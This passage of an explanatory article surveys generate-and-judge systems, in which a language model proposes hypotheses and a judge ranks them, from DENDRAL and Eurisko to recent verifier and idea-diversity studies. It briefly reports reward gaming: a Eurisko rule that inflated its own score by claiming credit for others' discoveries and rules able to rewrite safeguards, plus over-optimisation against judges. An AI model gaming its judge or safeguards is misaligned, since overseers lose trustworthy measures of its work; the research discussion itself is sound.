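# Generate-and-judge systems: pairing a model that proposes hypotheses with a model that ranks them

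## What is a generate-and-judge system?

A generate-and-judge system is a computer system that searches for an answer by producing many candidates and scoring them. One component, the proposer, produces the candidates, which may be hypotheses, explanations, programs or proofs. Another, the judge, scores, ranks or rejects them, and only the best-rated go on to a person or an experiment. In current systems the proposer is usually a language model. The judge may be a second language model, a proof checker, a statistical test or a laboratory. Examples include Google's Co-Scientist, which ranks biomedical hypotheses, and FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which score computer programs by running them. The design is useful when recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, a difference researchers call the generator–verifier gap.

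### The loop

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its developers set its internal numbers, often billions of them, by training it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. To write an answer, the software draws one token at random according to the computed probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Two runs on the same question can therefore diverge after a few words and end in different explanations.

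A setting called temperature controls how much a model's outputs vary between runs on the same prompt. The software raises each possible next token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Three tokens with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at T = 1 have about 78, 20 and 2 per cent at T = 0.5. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs give much the same text. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues used a temperature of zero when they wanted a single answer from a model and 0.7 when they wanted a hundred different ones (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021).

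Suppose a hospital laboratory has a bacterium that survives an antibiotic only when zinc is present in the growth medium. The goal, given to the system in writing, is to explain the effect in a way the laboratory can test within a month. The software runs the proposer 200 times to generate one candidate per run. One candidate is that zinc switches on a pump in the cell membrane that expels the drug. The judge, here a second language model with a list of criteria, scores each candidate out of ten, and the pump hypothesis gets the highest score, nine. Selection keeps the 25 candidates that scored seven or more. In an optional round of revision, the proposer receives the judge's objections and rewrites the remaining candidates. The revised pump hypothesis includes a prediction that zinc will no longer protect the cells if the pump's gene is deleted.

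The final test happens outside the system, in a laboratory. Researchers delete the gene and add zinc and the drug. The bacteria survive as before, so the pump hypothesis was wrong.

It was a false positive, a wrong candidate that the judge accepted. Suppose that the true explanation is an enzyme that destroys the drug and needs zinc to work, and that ten of the 200 candidates gave this explanation in some wording. The judge accepted six of those ten. The other four were false negatives, right candidates that it rejected. It also accepted 19 of the 190 wrong candidates, so its false positive rate, the share of wrong candidates accepted, was 10 per cent. Its precision, the share of accepted candidates that are right, was 6 out of 25, or 24 per cent. If a laboratory tested all 25, about three in four experiments would fail, even though the judge had rejected 90 per cent of the wrong candidates.

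Coverage is the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct, and it depends only on the proposer. If draws are independent and each has probability p of being correct, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 5 per cent, as in the zinc case, ten draws give a coverage of 40 per cent and a hundred give 99 per cent. If the model never produces the right idea, p is zero, and neither more draws nor a better judge will help.

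### Kinds of judge

Judges differ in price and in what a pass from them is worth. The table runs roughly from the strongest to the weakest.

| Judge | What a verdict costs | What a pass certifies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checker, such as a proof checker or a program that computes a score | Computing time, often seconds; someone must first write the problem in formal terms | That the candidate satisfies the rules as written |
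| Test on existing data | Computing time, plus the cost of collecting the data | Fit to those data |
| Laboratory experiment | Days to months of staff time, equipment and materials | That the predicted effect appeared under those conditions |
| Trained reward model | A set of rated examples to train on, then very little per candidate | Likeness to what the raters preferred |
| Prompted model judge | One more run of a language model | That this model, given this prompt, favoured the candidate |

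Only the exact checker can certify that something is true, and what it certifies is the formal statement. If that statement mistranslates the original question, even a valid proof answers a different question. Tests on data become less reliable as the number of candidates grows, because a few explanations will fit the same data set by luck. Experiments and data tests could reasonably swap places in the table. An experiment intervenes in the world, so it can distinguish a cause from a correlation, which recorded data often cannot do. But a single run is noisy, and a laboratory can run only a few.

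The difficulty of checking candidates has shaped what generate-and-judge systems have achieved. Zitnik and colleagues (2026) observe in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that candidates in mathematics and program search can be checked immediately at almost no cost, and that systems that generate and score many candidates in these fields have improved bounds on problems open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and its result answers only part of the question.

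Reward models and prompted judges are used when there is no easy test. A reward model learns from people's ratings. Cobbe and colleagues mention a forerunner from 2020, in which Nichols and others had a language model write many continuations of a story and ranked them with a model trained on human workers' preferences. Preference is the right thing to measure for stories, because there is no objectively best next line, but it is at best a clue to whether a hypothesis about zinc is true.

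### Before language models

The idea has roots outside computing. In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention, in which the mind produces variations without knowing which will succeed and keeps the ones that do. *Without Miracles*, Gary Cziko's book on selection theories of knowledge, quotes Campbell's claim that this process is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". Cziko concedes that some statements of the theory come close to tautology, but thinks it can also be stated in a form that evidence could refute.

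Simonton (2022) points out in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that Campbell never required "blind" variations to be random and never cited Darwin, but also never defined blindness exactly. Simonton, the theory's most prolific advocate, had himself equated "blind" with "random" and called the theory Darwinian, and he now regards both as mistakes. Critics object that creative people's ideas are guided by what they know. Simonton responds by treating guidance as a matter of degree. He gives an idea three numbers between 0 and 1, which are the probability p that it comes to mind at once, its eventual usefulness u, and the thinker's prior knowledge v of that usefulness. Its creativity is then c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v). An unlikely idea (p = 0.1) that proves very useful (u = 0.9) and began as an informed hunch (v = 0.5) scores 0.405. The last factor applies to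 generate-and-judge systems. If v were 1 for every idea, a judge would add nothing. A language model's candidates are far from random, but they still need a judge because v is well below 1.

Computer scientists arrived at the same scheme in a different way. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The trial-and-error method* treats Campbell's theory, Karl Popper's trial and error and the "generate and test" of early artificial intelligence as names for one mechanism. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described generate and test in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They said that stating a problem means designating a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions, and that solving it means generating something that passes the test.

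Much of the lecture concerns how to divide the work between the generator and the judge. To solve AX + B = CX + D, a crude program could try one number after another and substitute each into the equation. A better program subtracts CX and B from both sides, then divides by A − C. It reaches the answer without any wrong trials because part of the test is now built into the generator. Chess is harder to handle this way. A checkmate is easy to recognise, but no known generator produced only winning moves, so chess programs generated many moves and rated them with measures that Newell and Simon called "approximate, and often erroneous". They noted that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, while programs explored up to a million, and they thought brute force was an unpromising route to good chess. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion largely by searching vast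 numbers of positions, using a fast judge and enough computing power to make up for an unselective generator.

DENDRAL, a program that a Stanford group began in 1965, applied generate-and-test to a real scientific problem, inferring a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum. A mass spectrum is the record an instrument makes when it breaks molecules into charged fragments and sorts them by mass. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, describe three stages. First, a planner used the spectrum to derive constraints on which groups of atoms must be present or absent. A generator then listed every structure that met the constraints, each exactly once. Finally, a program named PREDICTOR used a theory of how molecules break to predict each candidate's spectrum, for comparison with the measured one. In a demonstration of the generator alone, a chemist entered the formula C12H14O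 and nine further constraints, such as the absence of three- and four-membered rings, and got back 47 structures. Choosing among them would have required more data or a chemist's judgement.

DENDRAL's generator listed every structure that the valences of the atoms allowed, using no other chemistry. In an early paper on the program, Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum compared its underlying algorithm to the legal move generator of a chess program. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 article on his own discovery program, reports that DENDRAL often found omissions in chemists' published lists of all the possible structures for various formulae. No language model guarantees this completeness, and a reader can't tell from two hundred of its samples which hypotheses are missing.

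Douglas Lenat's programs had no measured spectrum to test against. Lenat (1976), in his doctoral thesis *AM*, describes a program that started with 115 concepts from elementary set theory and 250 rules of thumb. The same rules proposed new concepts and estimated which were interesting enough to pursue. One rule was to take any function whose outputs can be put in order and look at the inputs that give extreme outputs. Applied to the function that lists a number's divisors, this rule picks out the numbers with the fewest, which are the primes. AM reached natural numbers, multiplication and primes in this way, and conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way. Its judge scored how interesting an idea was, not whether it was true. AM proved nothing, and on its own it found nothing new to mathematics. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled the excitement AM had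 caused and concluded that its promise "was not borne out".

Eurisko, the successor to AM, also treated its own rules of thumb as candidates and gave each a Worth score between 0 and 1,000. One new rule soon reached 999. Lenat later found that it waited for another part of the program to make a highly rated conjecture, then added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the rules could otherwise rewrite any safeguard, he had to make a small core of the code off-limits to them.

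Eurisko did better with an outside test. Lenat had it design fleets for a science-fiction wargame and judged them by simulated battles. Its fleets won the American national tournament in 1981 and 1982 by exploiting gaps in the rulebook. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and enough remained after the first hit. The simulator correctly measured success in the game, which had little to do with naval design. Lenat also did some of the judging himself, removing rules that looked wrong every morning and rewarding those he liked. He attributed about 60 per cent of the victory to himself and 40 per cent to Eurisko.

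Later systems added laboratory experiments to the loop. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot system for yeast genetics that King's group presented in the 2000s. Adam represented rival hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with robotic equipment, and updated the probability of each hypothesis based on the results.

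### Trained verifiers

All these judges ran on rules or simulations that people had written, or on physical experiments. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a judge instead. They used a new collection of 8,500 school mathematics problems, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The language models of 2021 often got such problems wrong because a single mistake ruins the rest of the solution. The team first trained a proposer on the problems, then drew 100 solutions from it for each training problem and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They then used these labels to train a second model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution is right. For each new problem, the system drew 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest.

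The verifier improved results about as much as Cobbe and colleagues would have expected from a model 30 times larger, though it did not help when there were too few training problems. The experiments also showed how the proposer and verifier depend on each other. Longer training kept improving the proposer's single best guess, but after the first few passes through the data, its guesses became too similar, so a set of 100 was less likely to include a correct solution. Cobbe and colleagues therefore stopped training the proposer after two passes.

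The labels were imperfect because a solution could reach the right number by faulty reasoning and still count as correct. Cobbe and colleagues also suspected that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse cues, since a large proposer with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. With their smaller, six-billion-parameter models, results improved as they increased the number of solutions per problem to about 400, then got worse. They explained that a wide enough search eventually turns up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Researchers now use the term over-optimisation for this pattern, in which the judge's score for the chosen answer keeps rising while the answer's real quality stalls or falls.

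## Is judging an idea easier than having one?

Cobbe and colleagues' verifier was useful because it could often recognise a correct solution that the proposer wrote only some of the time. Every generate-and-judge system needs a judge that recognises good answers more reliably than the proposer produces them, and everyday examples make this advantage look common. Finding the two primes that multiply to 8,051 takes most people several minutes with a calculator, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. A mathematician may spend years on a proof that a colleague can check in a week. Many people laugh at puns they couldn't have thought of.

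Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, sort such gaps into three kinds. In a computational gap, as with factors and proofs, a solution takes more work to find than to check. Nobody knows a way to solve very large Sudoku grids that is nearly as quick as checking a completed one. Whether such a method exists is the open P versus NP question. In an aesthetic gap, as with the pun, there is no objective measure of quality. A factual gap is the difference between recalling a name and recognising it in a list. Judging a scientific hypothesis can involve all three. The judge in the zinc example had to follow an argument, know some facts about bacteria and decide whether the idea was worth a month's work.

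### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the intuition into a number. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers from a proposer f. If answers are simply right or wrong, J(f) is the share that are right. A judge g then scores the answers, and each answer gets a weight based on its score, for example 1 if the score reaches a threshold and 0 if it does not. The gap is the improvement in average quality:

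gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)

In the zinc example, 5 per cent of the candidates were right before judging and 24 per cent afterwards, a gap of 19 percentage points. A proposer that is right 99 per cent of the time leaves room for a gap of only one point, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. For zinc, the relative gap is 19/95, or 20 per cent. Both numbers measure what the judge adds to a particular proposer, which is not quite the same as how good it is at judging.

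Song and colleagues had models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families write 128 answers to each question and score their own answers. On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of school mathematics problems, the smallest models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. With the more reliable ways of asking for a verdict, the relative gain from judging grew with the amount of computing used to train the model. When one model judged another's answers, the gain was larger with larger judges and smaller with larger proposers, because a capable proposer's mistakes are harder to spot.

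On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained from judging answers, even though a solution should be easier to check than to find. The biggest Qwen-2 model solved 9 per cent of the puzzles unaided, and 26 per cent of the answers it selected were right. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models could not reason well enough to check the answers. On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for Qwen-2 models of every size. They reason that a model has either learned a fact or not, so checking its answer doesn't help.

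Davidson and colleagues' experiments complicate the trivia result. The team trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them during training. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it, and the gap usually closed with more training. Commercial models showed a similar pattern. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, but when asked to judge scores, it accepted 80 per cent of the correct ones and rejected 88 per cent of the false ones. However, the researchers supplied those false scores, while Song and colleagues' models had to reject their own wrong guesses, which may be harder.

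Davidson and colleagues also found that when they retrained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models stated the new answer but also kept accepting the old one. A judge with this flaw could approve a hypothesis that rests on an overturned finding.

### Truths that are not in any text

Davidson and colleagues also found facts that the models could neither state nor reliably confirm, such as old winning lottery numbers, which few web pages record. Letting the models reason for longer made no meaningful difference.

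An untested hypothesis is a more extreme case, because nobody has written down the answer. A judge can check whether the zinc hypothesis contradicts known chemistry, whether similar pumps exist and whether the proposed experiment would test it. But unless the answer follows from facts already on record, the judge cannot tell by reading whether zinc still protects the bacteria once the pump's gene is gone, so its score measures how plausible the hypothesis is.

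### Models that write better than they judge

West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language tasks, such as continuing a dialogue or summarising a news article. In one version of each task the model wrote a response, and in the other it chose the right response from a list. On ten of the 13, at least one model beat people at writing but lost to them at choosing. With news summaries, GPT-4 always chose correctly when the wrong options were off topic, but only 19 per cent of the time when their errors were subtle.

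The comparison was with people, so it does not prove that the models found choosing harder than writing. The fall to 19 per cent is more worrying for generate-and-judge systems, because a good proposer's mistakes are usually subtle. *Variation in Verification*, a 2025 paper, reports that judges had more trouble detecting errors made by stronger models. Judges also recognised fewer of the correct answers on harder problems.

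Learning to solve problems does not reliably make a model a better judge. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained small models on mathematics, rewarding some for correct solutions and others for correct verdicts on their own solutions. They had every model judge solutions from a different model. Training to solve left the smallest model's accuracy as a judge at about 46 per cent, while training to judge raised it to 62 per cent. For the largest model, both kinds of training improved judging almost equally. Training to judge also made the models about as good at solving problems as training to solve did.

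### Correcting a first answer

A model that can recognise its own mistakes should be able to fix some of them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review their answer for problems and answer again, with no outside information. After two rounds, every model was less accurate than before on every set of questions. Earlier papers had reported gains, but Huang and colleagues found that some of these depended on an answer key, which the software used to stop revising once the answer was right. In another case, the revision prompt included instructions that the first prompt had left out.

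Newer models are better at correcting their own answers when those answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on problems that included logic puzzles, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Revision helped every model on these puzzles and spoiled at most 2.1 per cent of answers. It helped the strongest model much less on expert-level exam questions, correcting 10.6 per cent of the answers and spoiling 9.3 per cent.

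Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found more failures among 29 openly available models, some trained for reasoning. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on inferring causes from correlations. The table gives examples from the three studies, with accuracy in per cent. Huang and colleagues' figures show results after two rounds of revision, and the others show results after one.

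| Model | Task | First answer | After revision | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Common-sense questions | 75.8 | 41.8 | Huang and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | School mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | Huang and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 75.6 | 93.6 | Stav and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Logic puzzles | 97.0 | 100 | Stav and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Expert exam questions | 34.2 | 35.4 | Stav and colleagues |
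| Llama-3.1-8B | School mathematics | 17.4 | 43.0 | Zhang |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes-or-no reading questions | 80.8 | 72.3 | Zhang |

Zhang explains why good models have little to gain from revision. Let A be the share of first answers that are right, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and H the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then (1 − A) × R − A × H. The reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus got 1,220 of 1,319 school problems right at first. Revision repaired 27 of its 99 wrong answers (27 per cent) and spoiled only 2.5 per cent of the right ones, but that was 31 answers, so the model ended up with four fewer right answers. Zhang had capped the length of its reasoning, which cut short about half of the first attempts, and the model might do better with a higher limit.

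Neither 2026 study tested the strongest models available by the end of that year. Among the models they did test, the old failure is no longer general, but it persists when an answer contains nothing definite to check.

### Three conditions on a judge

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) set out three conditions for a useful judge. It must be sound, meaning that what it accepts is true. Judging a candidate must take far less work than producing one. The judge must also be robust under optimisation, meaning that a proposer trained to win its approval cannot regularly get false claims accepted. They conclude that such judges exist only in formal fields, where a proof checker, running a program or the rules of a game can determine whether a candidate is correct. Even in these fields, passing a set of tests does not guarantee that a program is correct.

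Other judges meet only some of the conditions. Laboratory experiments are expensive, and tests on existing data stop being robust once a proposer tries many explanations. A model judge is cheap to run, but its soundness varies with the task. Reddy and Karmakar argue that model judges are also not robust when a proposer optimises hard enough against them. They note that nobody can yet translate a claim such as "this drug target is promising" into a form a proof checker could handle.

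Asking a model judge the same question many times does not make it a sound judge. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Chien-Ping Lu (2026) shows that a majority vote makes a verdict more reliable when the checks are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong. But repeated runs of one language model share the same training, so their errors are not independent.

Writing good criteria for a judge is also hard. *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, a 2026 paper, points out that deciding whether a given answer is acceptable is a different task from listing every acceptable answer in advance. In the paper's experiments, tests written by language models rejected too many correct alternatives. In the zinc example, criteria written with pumps in mind could have excluded the enzyme.

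### Does the judge need to be a different model?

The simplest arrangement has one model criticise and revise its own ideas. *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* (Rodríguez Álvarez, 2026) compared this with a system of three models. A Mistral model proposed ideas, a Gemini model with web search criticised them over eight rounds, and a smaller Gemini model condensed the criticism. The comparison covered only two problems, removing salt from seawater and breaking parliamentary deadlock. Each arrangement ran 30 times.

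The full system beat a single direct prompt, scoring 0.232 against 0.053 on an index that multiplied measures of validity, feasibility, originality and rarity. But self-criticism scored 0.321, and 66 per cent of its ideas were specific, feasible and not duplicates, against 44 per cent for the full system. The full system led only slightly on originality (0.652 against 0.622) and rarity (0.848 against 0.830). Rodríguez Álvarez, a secondary-school student, acknowledges that a Gemini model rated feasibility, that no expert assessed the ideas, and that the full system used far more computing than a direct prompt. The results give no reason to prefer the full system, but the study tested only two problems, which is too few to rule it out.

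Using the same model in several roles can help a little. Song and colleagues asked models for verdicts in different ways, such as a plain "correct" or "incorrect" and a reasoned score out of ten, and found that the verdicts often disagreed. Keeping only answers that passed both checks raised one small model's gap to 7.7 points, from 5.3 with the better check alone. In Huang and colleagues' tests, debate between copies of GPT-3.5 did worse than a simple majority vote among separate answers. With nine responses per problem, debate got 83.0 per cent of school mathematics problems right and voting got 88.2 per cent.

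The largest comparison favours using a different model as the judge. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to graduate-level science. They measured the gain from judging as how much more often accepted answers were right than the proposer's answers overall. For newer reasoning models, the gain was smallest when a model judged its own answers, somewhat larger when it judged answers from another model in its family, and largest when it judged answers from other families. Judges accepted more wrong answers when the proposer's solutions resembled their own. Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than on questions of knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

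This seems to contradict Song and colleagues' finding that models with more training gained more from judging their own output. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of answers from the Qwen3 family and 73 per cent from DeepSeek's, but in only 1 or 2 per cent of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A further check by the same model would then catch few additional errors.

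Some of the advantage of using a judge from another family may come from the choice of proposers. When a strong model judges other families, many of the answers come from weaker models, which make more errors, and those errors are easier to catch. All nine sets of problems also had known answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much a judge from another family would help with untested hypotheses.

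## How does the proposer find candidates?

The simplest way to get more candidates is to run the same prompt again. A system can also change the prompt, supply published papers, make the model combine unrelated concepts, use several models, or build new candidates from the highest-ranked earlier ones. Most of these methods exist because a language model given the same prompt tends to repeat the same few ideas.

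### Running the same prompt again

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics, such as reducing factual errors in language models. Each prompt included six example ideas, ten relevant papers chosen at random from a larger set, and the titles of all previous ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them.

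Si and colleagues found duplicates with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. An idea counted as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea exceeded 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas were not duplicates. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch until the total number of distinct ideas levelled off. A reader who sees one idea at a time would not notice the repetition, and reviewers in the same study rated the system's best ideas as more novel than those of human experts.

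Embeddings respond to wording as well as meaning, so the true number of distinct ideas may be higher. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives an example from another embedding model. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37, while a language model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart skipping rope scored 0.71, largely because both products came with sensors, tracking and an app.

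Running the model more times adds little coverage because it mostly produces the same likely ideas again. If the right idea appears on average once in 100,000 runs, 4,000 runs have only about a 4 per cent chance of including it.

Raising the temperature takes no extra compute, but it changes the wording more readily than the idea. Deng and colleagues found that it did not close the gap in variety between GPT-4o and people. In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) built a sampler that favoured less likely tokens wherever the model was uncertain about the next token. Compared with ordinary sampling, the output contained about twice as many four-token sequences absent from the model's training data, but its ideas were not detectably different.

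### Why candidates come out alike

Different models also repeat one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, 50 times per request. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about wealth and success, two Qwen models wrote identical sentences.

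Those scores overstate how much the models repeat ideas, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 models in the original project. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so the models' ideas still converge to some extent. Neither team has a matching set of human answers to show how much people would repeat one another.

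Schaeffer and colleagues also had 15 newer models write 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. People have used that metaphor since antiquity, so the models may partly be copying a human habit. The other answers included 36 further comparisons, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Most of the rare ones came from answers that listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons never appeared in an answer that gave only one. The models could produce unusual ideas, but they seldom did when asked for a single answer.

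Deng and colleagues trace the sameness of a model's ideas to how models store knowledge. Each person knows a small and unusual part of what humanity knows, so a birdwatcher and a programmer will have different ideas for a fitness product. A language model pools the writing of millions of people, and every session starts from the same pool. Within a session, the model also predicts each new idea from text that includes the earlier ones, which keeps the new idea close to them.

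Their experiment separated these effects. Ninety-nine people and 99 GPT-4o sessions each proposed ten fitness products, one at a time. A language model labeled the ideas using 28 categories for the kind of exercise, the psychological need and the form of the product. People got stuck on their early ideas as much as GPT-4o did, and both added about one new category per idea. They differed in their first ideas. Ten people's first ideas covered 14.3 categories on average, while ten first ideas from GPT-4o covered 8.7. Ten from the newer GPT-5.6 Sol covered only 4.2, and ten identical ideas would have covered three.

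Training on human preferences probably makes this worse. Raters tend to prefer familiar text, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls typicality bias, and developers then train models to produce the kind of text raters preferred. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu, which found that models kept their variety when they learned from example answers but became less varied when developers trained them on preferences.

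When asked for research ideas, models repeatedly propose connecting separate lines of work. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 published papers and identified four to eight earlier papers behind each one. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked for a new idea. Connecting separate lines of work was the aim of between 47 and 64 per cent of the models' ideas, compared with 12 per cent of the published ones. In a closer look at two of the models, "integrate" was the main operation in 34 per cent of their ideas and 2 per cent of the published ones. Researchers more often replaced a weak component or separated two mechanisms that others had treated as one.

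The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because published papers have been through years of selection and the models' ideas were first attempts. But other evidence also suggests that models omit whole kinds of hypothesis. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), a survey of 6,749 researchers, reports that no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, such as that zinc makes no difference to the bacteria.

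### Changing the prompt

Deng and colleagues tested two inexpensive remedies. To vary the starting points, they gave each session the viewpoint of a randomly chosen ordinary person, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. To reduce the influence of early ideas, they had the model write ten short titles, then make them bolder and more distinct before expanding them. The table shows how many different combinations of exercise, need and product form appeared in 830 ideas from each group.

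| Source of the ideas | Different combinations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85 |
| GPT-4o, revising titles first | 152 |
| People, revising titles first | 184 |
| People | 196 |
| GPT-4o, with ordinary viewpoints and revised titles | 240 |

Ordinary viewpoints produced more combinations than those of famous fitness entrepreneurs (208 against 164 in the full set of 99 sessions). The gains required only a longer prompt and some extra text. But the experiment counted kinds of product without measuring their quality, and nobody has shown that the same prompts would widen a search for scientific explanations.

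Asking for originality helps less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor prompt, including one that cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery. The strongest rewordings cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 per cent to about 34. The effective number of ideas, a measure that gives rare ideas little weight, rose from 3.3 to at most 4.0, an increase that could have been due to chance.

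In another method, verbalised sampling, the software prompts the model for several answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) explains why this could help. A model trained to follow instructions can describe a range of answers that it fails to reproduce when given the same question many times.

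### Adding literature, models and reasoning

Retrieved papers give the proposer facts it may lack, but they also narrow the range of its ideas. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) compared five ways of choosing papers with using none. With reasoning switched on, models' ideas were 17 to 25 per cent less varied when generated from the same papers than when generated without any. Ideas from different sets of papers varied more, so a system can recover some variety by changing the papers between runs. More detail about the same papers does not help. When Chen, Zhao and Cohan gave two models summaries of full papers instead of abstracts, the models' ideas moved further from the published pattern.

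A knowledge graph, which stores findings as linked entries, can lead the proposer to material that a keyword search would miss. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built one from 13,000 studies of how AI models work and used it to generate hypotheses about those models. When they removed the graph, the hypotheses were less varied and the variety levelled off sooner. They measured variety by the distance between embeddings, which does not show whether the additional hypotheses were any good.

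In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a graph of papers to give three copies of one model different expertise. Each copy received a summary of a separate line of research, and the three then debated a joint proposal. Two model judges compared this system with three others on 100 topics and ranked it first overall, but second on feasibility. Two human researchers who ranked proposals on ten of the topics also put it first. The team did not equalise the amount of computation each system used, so some of the advantage may come from using more.

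Using several models adds less variety than one would expect from their number. When Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers to a request from 25 models, the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that those 50 would have come from about 22 models if the models were interchangeable, and from one if they had nothing in common. In Chen, Zhao and Cohan's study, ideas from Qwen and DeepSeek models on the same papers had a similarity of 0.83 to each other, compared with 0.72 and 0.78 to the published idea.

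The evidence conflicts on whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, propose a wider range of ideas. The survey of scientists found that they explored more widely, while models without reasoning converged on a narrow set of hypotheses. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tested marketing ideas, found no consistent relationship between reasoning and variety. When Chen, Zhao and Cohan switched reasoning on in two models, both relied more on the approach they already used most, which was to connect separate lines of work. The share of such ideas rose from 50 to 71 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 52 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature* tested four models from 2026 in the same way. Reasoning improved the quality of all four models' ideas but reduced the variety of three.

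Comparing one model with and without reasoning is fairer than comparing separate models, which differ in many other ways. In such tests, reasoning usually makes each idea better but the whole set less varied.

### Forced pairs and earlier winners

Forced pairing gives the model concepts to combine instead of letting it choose them. *The Ramon Llull's Thinking Machine for Automated Ideation* (2025) drew research terms at random and had Gemini 1.5 Pro turn them into a title. Given "theory of mind" and "variational inference", for example, Gemini proposed using the statistical method to study how models represent other minds. The ideas were varied but did not necessarily match directions that researchers in the field recognised, which could mean they were original or that they made little sense.

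A system can also build on candidates that have already scored well. In evolutionary program search, for example, a model varies or merges the best programs so far. The method needs a judge at every round, and the candidates can become more alike as they descend from a few early winners.

To prevent that, software can group similar candidates into clusters and develop only one from each. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) found that generating and ranking ideas produced no strong ones apart from duplicates. The ideas also had to be revised, and revising a varied subset worked better than revising all of them, which wasted effort on near-copies. Clustering saves money by avoiding this waste, but it cannot supply ideas missing from the pool.

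Greater variety among candidates does not always improve the best one. Ono Filho had models write rules for packing items into as few containers as possible, a task in which a program can measure how well each rule works. Regularly interrupting the models with a new subject produced three to four times as many distinct, working rules, but the best rule was no better than without the interruptions.

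### Daydreaming: searching without a question

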